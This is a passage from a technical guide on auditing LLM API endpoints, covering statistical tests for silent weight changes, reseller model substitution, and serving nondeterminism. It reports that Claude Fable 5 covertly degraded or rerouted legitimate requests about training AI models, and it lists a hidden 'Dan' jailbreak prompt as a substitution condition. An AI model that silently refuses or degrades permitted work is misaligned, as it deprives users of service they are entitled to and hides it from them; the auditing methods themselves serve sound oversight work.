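The higher this number is, the fewer changes the best possible test will miss. What happens at low temperature depends on k, the number of tokens that share the top score:

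- If k = 1, SNR²(h) → 0 as τ → 0.
- If k ≥ 2, SNR²(h) → ∞ as τ → 0, for almost every direction h.

The paper calls this a phase transition. With a single favorite, the choice stops being random as the temperature falls. Σ then shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/τ² grows, and a small change in the weights doesn't change the answer. If there is a tie, the choice stays random and Σ doesn't vanish, so the growth of 1/τ² makes the ratio grow without limit.

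Exact ties should almost never occur if scores can take any value. The paper reports many in practice, and attributes them to rounding and to small numerical variations between identical requests. Border inputs on real endpoints therefore only approximate the ties in the theorem, and the evidence that they work comes from the experiments.

Border inputs are simple to find. The auditor sends many one-token prompts, each three times at temperature 0, and keeps the ones that get more than one answer. At least one turned up on 73% of 131 endpoints after 1,000 prompts. A longer search that included reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, found at least one on 78%. The auditor has to search on the day of the audit and again after any detected change, because one model's border inputs are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for a different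 model.

The result can also depend on who serves the model. In an earlier search on 93 endpoints, the researchers found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API, but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock after about 15,000 requests. Many endpoints also behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, which Chauvin calls a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. An auditor who took the baseline at temperature 0 should therefore not switch to 0.01 later.

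### How many samples a border input needs

In its simplest form, the B3IT test compares two lists of tokens: the ones that appeared in n₁ reference answers and the ones that appeared in n₂ later answers. If a token is on one list and missing from the other, the test reports a change. It gives a false alarm when the tie is still there but one sample happens to miss a token. For k equally likely tokens, the probability of this is at most

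k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens and 50 reference answers, the first term is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, which is practically zero. The second term depends on the number of later answers:

- With 3 later answers, it is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.
- With 10 later answers, it is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002.

If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three samples will all match a quarter of the time. Ten samples are enough to show both answers. With three equally likely answers, more are needed, because the chance that ten samples miss at least one is about 3 × (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.05.

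The opposite error, missing a real change, is very rare if the change makes one token win every time. It happens only if the 50 reference answers never included the losing token, which has a probability of at most (1/2)⁵⁰. A change is easier to miss if it affects only part of the traffic. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If each request independently has a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, there is a 59% chance that three requests all miss the faulty servers and a 17% chance that ten do.

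Chauvin and colleagues used 5 border inputs with 3 later answers each in their experiments. Under the simple yes-or-no rule, each prompt has a 25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm across the five is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, which would make the test useless. They instead used the *total variation distance* between the two samples, averaged over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples.

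The effect of averaging is easy to calculate for two-way ties with a reference of exactly 50/50. If nothing has changed, three later answers split two to one with probability 3/4, giving a distance of 1/6, or are all the same with probability 1/4, giving a distance of 1/2, so the expected distance is 0.25. If a change has broken every tie so that one token always wins, the distance is 1/2 on all five prompts. An auditor who reports a change only when all five prompts reach 1/2 has a false-alarm rate of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. If four out of five are enough, the rate rises to 1.6%, but the test can also detect a change that leaves one tie intact.

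Fifteen answers to a single border input would give even fewer false alarms, but the test would miss any change that didn't disturb that input's tie. This probably explains why 5 prompts with 10 answers each did better in the benchmark than 1 prompt with 50.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for 15 requests per hour. At a similar price, the best competing method that uses only outputs, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61. Raising that method's AUC to 0.88 cost $67 a year. For models fine-tuned for a single step, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

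The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, and one of the changes is publicly confirmed. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The company announced this in its changelog, but a program still calling the old name would have kept getting answers.

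Two of the other seven were DeepSeek-V3-0324 endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and the authors suggest that the two companies may have made a similar swap. This is only a guess, since one company's announcement is weak evidence about what two others did.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

An auditor who tests an endpoint every hour at a 1% error rate (α = 0.01) should expect about 88 false alarms from the 8,760 tests in a year, even if the endpoint never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 21%.

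The auditor could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% by lowering α to 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057, for each hourly test. A permutation test with 10 early and 10 later responses can't produce a p-value that low. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of 10, and swapping the groups doesn't change S, so at least two splits always give the observed value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. With 24 responses per group, the smallest possible p-value is well below α, but the auditor needs several hundred thousand shuffles to estimate such small probabilities.

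Confirming each alarm with a second test is often easier. Two independent tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, both raise a false alarm 0.01% of the time, or about once a year. Tests that share a baseline aren't fully independent, because an unusual baseline would distort both, so the auditor can set aside half of the audit-day responses as the baseline for the second test. The four-day condition in the B3IT study applies the same idea more strictly.

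All this matters mainly for continuous monitoring. A hospital checking whether last year's audit still applies before it renews an endpoint needs only one test, so a 1% error rate per test is also its overall error rate.

### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues designed Stability Monitor for continuous use, and its statistics account for repeated testing. Every few hours it takes a *fingerprint* of the endpoint, a collection of 800 short answers to a fixed set of prompts. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares the new fingerprint with the baseline. The prompts are the same for every model, so the auditor doesn't have to search for suitable ones.

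For each prompt, the comparison uses the *energy distance*. If X and X′ are random answers from the baseline, Y and Y′ are random answers from the new fingerprint, and ‖·‖ is the distance between two embeddings, it is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

This distance measures how much further apart answers are across the two dates than within each date. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. If every answer is "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0, the distance is 2(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of "yes" on the two dates. A move from 50% to 80% gives 0.18. The monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value for the total.

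It then combines the p-values over time using *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. The chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 can therefore check its evidence every hour for years with a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%. Leshin and colleagues do not report the threshold they use. The guarantee depends on a sound p-value at each step, and an unrepresentative baseline would bias every comparison until the next reset.

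The researchers tested the system on a model they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and making one change at a time.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Different model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| New version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Different inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Weights stored less precisely | Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
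| Slightly lower temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change produced exactly one alarm. The software change didn't alter the model's trained weights, yet it set off the alarm just as fast as a completely different model did, so an auditor can't tell from the alarm or its speed whether W has changed. All the weight changes in the experiment are also large, with none as small as TinyChange's single step of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a small update based on a week of use.

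The temperature change was too small to establish from any one comparison, but the accumulated evidence revealed it. At one fingerprint every three hours, collecting 18 would take more than two days.

In November 2025, the monitor recorded no change events for Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, but almost every fingerprint at DeepInfra triggered one. DeepInfra probably did not replace the model every few hours. An endpoint that spreads requests over different machines can vary constantly, so alarms on it are hardly informative. The Parasail alarm described earlier is more useful because the company confirmed the hardware switch that caused it.

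After each alarm, Stability Monitor makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline. This suits an engineer who wants to know about the next change. An auditor should also keep the fingerprint from the day of the audit, because an endpoint that has been stable since March may still differ from the one audited in January.

### What providers still allow in 2026

The most sensitive methods need access that the newest models often don't give.

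| Method | What it needs from the endpoint | Later requests per test | Smallest change to the weights in its experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | Temperature near 0 and a visible first token | 15 | One step of fine-tuning |
| Stability Monitor | Answers only | 800 | 8-bit storage or a new model version |

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, returns no logprobs, accepts no custom temperature, and has reasoning that can't be switched off. These limits rule out both logprob tracking and B3IT. OpenAI's earlier record of zero suspected changes comes from a kind of test that outsiders can't repeat on Astra. Auditors have to compare samples of its answers instead, as Stability Monitor does, and pay for the reasoning behind each one.

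OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists some smaller models in the family, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as able to run with reasoning off. It tells developers to remove the temperature and logprob settings whenever reasoning is on, which implies that these settings work when it is off. A test with reasoning off can reveal new weights, but it may miss a change in how the provider runs the model's reasoning, which could matter more to a customer who always has reasoning on.

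Gateways can add their own restrictions. In September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 output tokens, though requests through OpenAI's own API did not. One-token tests through OpenRouter stopped working within an hour.

According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, and a request that includes it goes through with the setting ignored. An auditor who sets the temperature to 0 could get normal answers and mistake hundreds of prompts with several reasonable replies for border inputs. To check, the auditor can ask for a random animal 20 times at temperature 0. If the answers include several different animals, the setting probably had no effect. By contrast, Anthropic returns an error if a request tries to switch off Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning.

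## Test whether the endpoint serves the model it names

An endpoint can be stable and still serve the wrong model. If a reseller has answered requests for GPT-5 with a much smaller model since the day it opened, a test against the audit-day baseline won't detect the substitution, because the baseline came from the smaller model too. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which 11 of 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed an identity check. In one substitution the survey documented, an endpoint labeled GPT-5 served GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

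The auditor can still use a two-sample test, but P now comes from a *reference model*, a trusted copy of the model that the provider says the endpoint serves.

### Asking the model its name

The name a model gives when prompted is weak evidence of which model the endpoint serves, and it doesn't replace statistical tests. A model can't look up its own weights, so the name it gives comes from its training or from the system prompt.

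Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put identity questions to four open models and their compressed copies, 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer ("Gemma", "Google DeepMind"), but they answered correctly less than 5% of the time when asked about their size or numerical precision. A customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and gets the 8-billion one would therefore still be told that the model is Llama.

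A system prompt can also easily override the name a model gives for itself. When the prompt said "You are LLaMA", Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models identified themselves correctly much less often, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt. A correct name is therefore almost no evidence that the endpoint serves that model, although a wrong name is a reason to investigate.

### Where a trusted reference comes from

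For a model with public weights, the auditor can download the files at a specific commit and run them for comparison. The copy needs the same temperature, length limit and prompt format as the endpoint, or the test will detect those differences instead. This is expensive for large models, and few customers can run a 405-billion-parameter Llama.

For a closed model, the developer's own API can serve as the reference for testing resellers. An outsider can test, for example, whether a reseller's GPT-6 Sol behaves like OpenAI's. Outsiders can't use this method to check whether OpenAI's own endpoint runs the weights OpenAI says it runs, because they have no independent copy to compare it with. Checking that requires evidence produced with OpenAI's help.

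If the endpoint returns log probabilities, the auditor can compare them with the reference model's, much as in logprob tracking. Cai and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than text. B3IT is less suited to this test because border inputs found at one provider may not exist at another. Most of the time, the auditor has only text to work with.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It needs a *kernel*, a function k that measures how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are random answers from the reference, and y and y′ are random answers from the endpoint to the same prompt, then

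MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

This is the average similarity within each set minus the similarity between the sets. The paper's preferred kernel, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the river was cold" and "the river was wide", and the endpoint answers with "a river ran dry" and "a river ran south". If each word is a token, the two reference answers match in three positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. Each reference answer matches each endpoint answer in one position, "river". The estimate is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, the estimate would be close to zero on average, and a permutation test shows how far from zero it can get by chance.

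Counting matches makes the test quick to compute and gives it a blind spot. The formula simplifies to

MMD²(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σₜ (Pᵢ(t) − Qᵢ(t))²

where Pᵢ(t) is the probability that the reference has token t at position i, and Qᵢ(t) is the same for the endpoint. Only the token frequencies at each position matter. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" half the time each, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car", the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels without this blind spot, but those needed more samples. The simplest of them counts only exact duplicates, and two 50-token answers are rarely identical.

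In simulations, each test used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. The alternatives were *quantized* copies, which store the model's weights less precisely to save memory, and copies that put a hidden statistical watermark in their text. Median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia text.

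Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. A provider could reasonably run Llama at full or 16-bit precision, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 (35%) differed from both: all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At the 1% error rate they used, they would expect less than one failure by chance. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed.

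The test shows that the output distribution differs, and W is only one possible reason, so the figure doesn't establish that a third of providers swap models. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's are, but its sample answers were also less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could cause even with the right weights.

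### One answer per prompt

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts many times, which costs money and looks unusual. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint once and do the repetition on the auditor's own copy:

1. Choose 100 ordinary user prompts. Get one answer to each from the endpoint and 100 from the reference model.
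2. Score every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the reference model. If a token was the reference's first choice, its rank is 1; if it was the tenth choice, its rank is 10. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores, and express it as a number between 0 and 1. Break ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

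If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it serves another model, its answers will often contain tokens that the reference finds unlikely, and the numbers will bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With the n numbers sorted from smallest to largest, it is

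ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four evenly spread values, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, give 0.02. Four bunched ones, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, give 0.62.

The method needs the reference model's token probabilities, so in practice it works only for open weights.

Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power as the share of substituted responses rose from 0 to 100%, and summarised the results as the area under the power curve. A test that missed every substitution below some share and caught every one above it would score 1 minus that share, so a score of 0.6 roughly means that the test starts to work when 40% of responses come from the wrong model. A useless test scores about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Both methods in the table used 100 responses from the endpoint per test.

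| What the endpoint served instead | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt ("Dan") | 0.895 | 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in 4-bit storage | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B in 4-bit storage | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B in 4-bit storage | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in 8-bit storage | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B in 8-bit storage | 0.049 | 0.090 |
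| Gemma-2-9B in 8-bit storage | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Cai and colleagues got results similar to those in the 8-bit rows. On smaller models, Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time, even when the copy produced every answer. They also trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples per model version to tell originals from 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart 98% of the time. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against 8-bit storage, so the papers disagree, but it would be unwise to treat a pass on a text test as evidence of full precision.

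### Testing a reseller of closed models

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that needs only text from both sides. The tester asks the model to pick at random from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colors. Models have strong and different biases in these choices, so the answers form a fingerprint.

The auditor first sends five such questions to the official API 1,000 times each and records how often each answer appears. In each audit, the auditor sends the same questions to the reseller 50 times each, 250 requests in all. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. If the answer is 7 in 700 of the official model's 1,000 responses and in 20 of the reseller's 50, the p-value is about 0.00001.

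The method combines the five p-values with a formula that lets a single revealing question decide the result:

T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(1/2 − pⱼ))

combined p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

Miao and colleagues raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, which contributes 3,183 to the sum. If the other four questions have p-values of 0.5, they contribute nothing, and the combined p-value is 0.0005. But a single p-value of 0.9999 contributes −3,183, which would cancel the contribution from a p-value of 0.0001. When both endpoints always give the same answer to a question, its p-value is 1, where the tangent has no finite value, so an auditor should leave such questions out.

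Miao and colleagues took 16 models, including the recent GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and tested all 240 ways of passing one off as another. For the four models in their cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 50 answers per question. Auditing one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the stored reference cost at most $0.96.

The results were much less clear when the reseller served the right model with different settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as a request for JSON output, and GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes, such as an added persona. A failed test therefore means that the reseller's service differs from the official one, but the difference may have an ordinary explanation,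 such as different settings.

### Choices of tools

Added system prompts are common. Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the expected counts, and found that 44% of the endpoints deviated from the model's official prompt format. Extra tokens suggest that the provider has added its own text.

In one experiment, five small open models ran with unchanged weights and each of three added system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Any alarm in these 15 cases would wrongly suggest that the model had been substituted. Model Equality Testing raised 10 alarms and the rank-based test raised 8. The single space alone triggered Model Equality Testing for three of the five models.

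Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral-7B, which left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one place, and Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

Wang and colleagues propose AgentProv, which compares models' actions rather than their wording. Many models can call *tools*, outside programs such as a calendar or an email service. AgentProv gives the model a neutral request ("schedule a meeting") and several tools that would do the job equally well, in random order, and records which one it calls. Because of their training, models differ in which tools they tend to call. The auditor runs each of 20 such situations 50 times and compares the choices using MMD, with a kernel that counts only identical choices in the same situation.

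AgentProv raised 1 false alarm in the 15 cases (7%). AgentProv and the two text tests each told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 different models. The false-alarm comparison is small and its five models all have under 2 billion parameters, so the 7% rate may not carry over to large commercial models. On nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, AgentProv found no difference from OpenAI's own API.

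Whether the text tests' alarms count as false depends on what the auditor wants to know. AgentProv is the better choice for checking whether the weights are right. But a hidden jailbreak prompt also doesn't change the weights, and an auditor would want to know about it, so a text test is worth running as well.

### One name, several models

Because resolution can vary from one request to the next, a substitute may answer only some of them. Suppose a provider sends a random share s of requests to a substitute with distribution A. The endpoint's distribution is then

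Q = (1 − s)P + sA

and the discrepancy from the reference is

MMD²(P, Q) = s² MMD²(P, A)

If the substitute answers 20% of requests, the signal is 4% as strong as with full substitution, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect it. This explains why Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing did little better than chance at 20%. AgentProv's measurements follow the formula fairly well. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o on half the requests, the discrepancy, after subtracting the background level, was 29% of that for full substitution, against a predicted 25%. The test raised an alarm at 60% substitution but not at 50%.

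If the auditor has a fingerprint of the likely substitute, they can estimate the share of answers that come from it, s. If the official model picks 7 in 70% of answers, the substitute in 20%, and the endpoint in 55%, then 0.7(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.55, so s = 30%. Miao and colleagues generalise this to five questions and a list of candidate models. In simulations where each model supplied half the answers, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 with 1,000. The true substitute was always on the list in these simulations, and its share was the same for every question.

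A real provider may not choose at random which queries go to the genuine model. It could send only the test queries it recognises, just as it could hide an update from the hourly "x" prompt. Public benchmark questions are especially easy to recognise, so an audit made of them could give a perfect result for a service that no paying customer receives. Ordinary-looking queries help because a provider that can't tell them from customers' requests can't treat them differently. The rank-based test has an advantage here because it uses 100 different prompts taken from real conversations, whereas 50 repetitions of "pick a number" stand out. Fresh, private questions also help. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, and it passed on the situations it had trained on but failed on new ones. None of this makes a test undetectable, and Zhu and colleagues have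 not tried theirs against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

### Claude Fable 5

Routing can also depend on a request's topic, as it did when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Users could see when the fallback described earlier had sent a declined request to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building competing AI models and did not tell users. The limits affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that they covered tasks such as training language models and debugging AI code, and describes the mechanism as quiet rerouting to a lesser model. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* mentions only degraded performance. The difference matters to an auditor because rerouting changes W, while degraded performance could also come from an added instruction, which changes S and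 leaves the weights the same.

After protests from researchers, Anthropic told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restriction but now tells users when their request has triggered it and been refused or sent to a less capable model.

A random sample would probably have missed the hidden version. If each request has a 0.03% chance of taking the restricted route, the probability that n requests all miss it is

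(1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

With 1,000 requests, the auditor has a 74% chance of never reaching the route. The auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and one odd answer among 10,000 would not noticeably change any of the statistics above.

The 0.03% is an average over all of Fable 5's traffic, though, so a machine-learning laboratory might trigger the route every day even if a pharmacy's assistant never does. The auditor should therefore list the topics that the provider restricts or is likely to restrict, and sample each one separately. If the route is used for 30% of requests about training language models, an auditor who sends 20 such requests has a 99.9% chance of triggering it at least once.

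The auditor then has to recognise a degraded answer without a reference copy of Fable 5. The auditor can give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same set of tasks, some on the restricted topic and others of equal difficulty on other topics. If Fable 5 is clearly better on every topic except the restricted one, something is treating that topic differently.

Visible redirection can also distort an audit. Fable 5 went offline for 19 days and came back in July with a new classifier, which Anthropic warned might flag some legitimate coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the benchmark group BridgeMind then reran its tests, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed fallback to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and the explanation depends on a strong assumption. If the score is an average over tasks marked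 out of 100, fallback alone can cause that drop only if Opus 4.8 averages about 30 or less on the tasks it took over. Scoring the redirected tasks separately, using the model name in each response to identify them, would show whether fallback explains the drop.

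## Separate a change of weights from a change in the serving system

Once a test has shown that an endpoint changed, the auditor has to find out whether the provider changed the weights (W) or the serving system around them (S). Anthropic promises its customers that the weights for each model ID will stay fixed, but it doesn't promise this for the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. If a previously stable ID starts to behave differently, it tells them that an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause".

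Anthropic benefits if customers believe this, but none of the six faults it has explained in two postmortems involved a change of weights. The assumption is therefore reasonable for Anthropic's models, though it doesn't prove what happened in a particular case and may not hold for a company that promises less.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Identical weights can give different outputs because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds that to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

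A model does a huge number of such additions for every token, so doing them in a different order gives slightly different scores. This matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token, so the first run picks "know", the second picks "have", and each generates the rest of its answer from there.

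Graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of those additions to the timing of the threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits each time, and ordinary inference doesn't use operations whose results depend on which thread finishes first.

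According to the lab, the main cause is *batching*. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The server's *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, may split up a sum differently in a small batch than in a large one. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch.

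The audit-day baseline should cover at least a full day because load on the serving system follows the working day. Random thread timing alone would produce much the same noise at any hour.

### A thousand answers at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were the same when the lab used batch-invariant kernels.

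No answer made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two answers picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time. If an auditor saves one long answer in January and gets a different one in June, the difference is almost no evidence that the weights changed, even at temperature 0.

The experiment used one prompt and one model, whereas Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both figures fell to zero when the researchers used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit format. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three of them. On the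 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points. An auditor who runs a short mathematics test once and finds a drop of a few points cannot conclude that the weights have changed.

Providers can remove the variation caused by batching, but doing so slows serving. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 answers with batch-invariant kernels and 26 seconds without. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one test, a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies use these modes mostly for debugging. The slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant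 kernels that DeepSeek built for its own training and inference.

An auditor can ask the provider for a deterministic mode, in which repeated requests at temperature 0 should give identical text. One differing token then shows that something has changed, but not necessarily the weights. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels can give different results on different GPU designs, so a move to newer chips could change the text. The provider may also process the audit's requests differently from customers' requests. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, proposes a system that protects reproducibility only for the requests that need it.

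### Quantization

Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, is a borderline case between W and S. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and a weight of 0.30 is rounded to about 0.297. With 4 bits there are only 16, and it is rounded to 0.25. Quantization therefore changes the numbers that determine the output, so strictly the endpoint no longer serves the same snapshot. Chauvin and colleagues also count quantization as a model change, along with fine-tuning, and class new GPUs and kernels as software and hardware changes.

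However, plain rounding involves no training. It computes the new weights from the old ones without any user data, so it isn't in-operation parameter change. Providers usually do it for speed and cost, the same reasons they change kernels.

A workable rule is to count a change as a change in W if it alters the weight values used in the calculation. LayerCast, a system proposed by Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. Moving an endpoint from ordinary 16-bit serving to LayerCast changes S, because the weights keep the same values. Compressing those weights to 8 bits changes their values, and therefore W. A server can do this rounding when it loads the model, so a hash of the original file would still match. The auditor should therefore ask about precision separately and report it on its own line, for example "same trained snapshot, served at 8 bits".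 Outputs may not reveal the compression, since the text tests described earlier often missed 8-bit copies.

### Tokenizers, sampling and added prompts

Many APIs report the number of input tokens, which changes when the provider switches tokenizers, or adds a prompt and includes it in the count. An auditor can distinguish the two by sending prompts of different lengths. If prompts that used to count as 100 and 1,000 tokens now count as 140 and 1,040, the provider has probably added 40 tokens of its own text. If they now count as 120 and 1,200, the tokenizer has probably changed. This would usually mean a new model as well, since a model's weights are trained for a particular tokenizer.

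Sampling faults are easiest to spot on endpoints that return log probabilities calculated before sampling. At temperature 1, a token with a probability of 30% should appear in about 30 of 100 answers. If it now appears in only 10 but its log probability is the same as on audit day, the model's calculation is intact and the software is picking tokens incorrectly.

Added prompts are harder to distinguish from weight changes, because an instruction can have the same effect as fine-tuning. For example, the instruction "Keep answers short" and training on short answers can both shorten a model's answers.

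### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. On August 5, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers configured for an upcoming version with a 1-million-token context window. The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on September 18. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

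The routing was also "sticky", so after a request reached a wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. In the worst hour, a single request had a 16% chance of reaching a wrong server. Ten separate conversations would have had about an 83% chance of reaching one at least once, while ten messages in one conversation might have had little more than a 16% chance. An auditor should therefore start a new conversation for every sample.

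On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The problem lasted three days for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and eight days for Sonnet 4.

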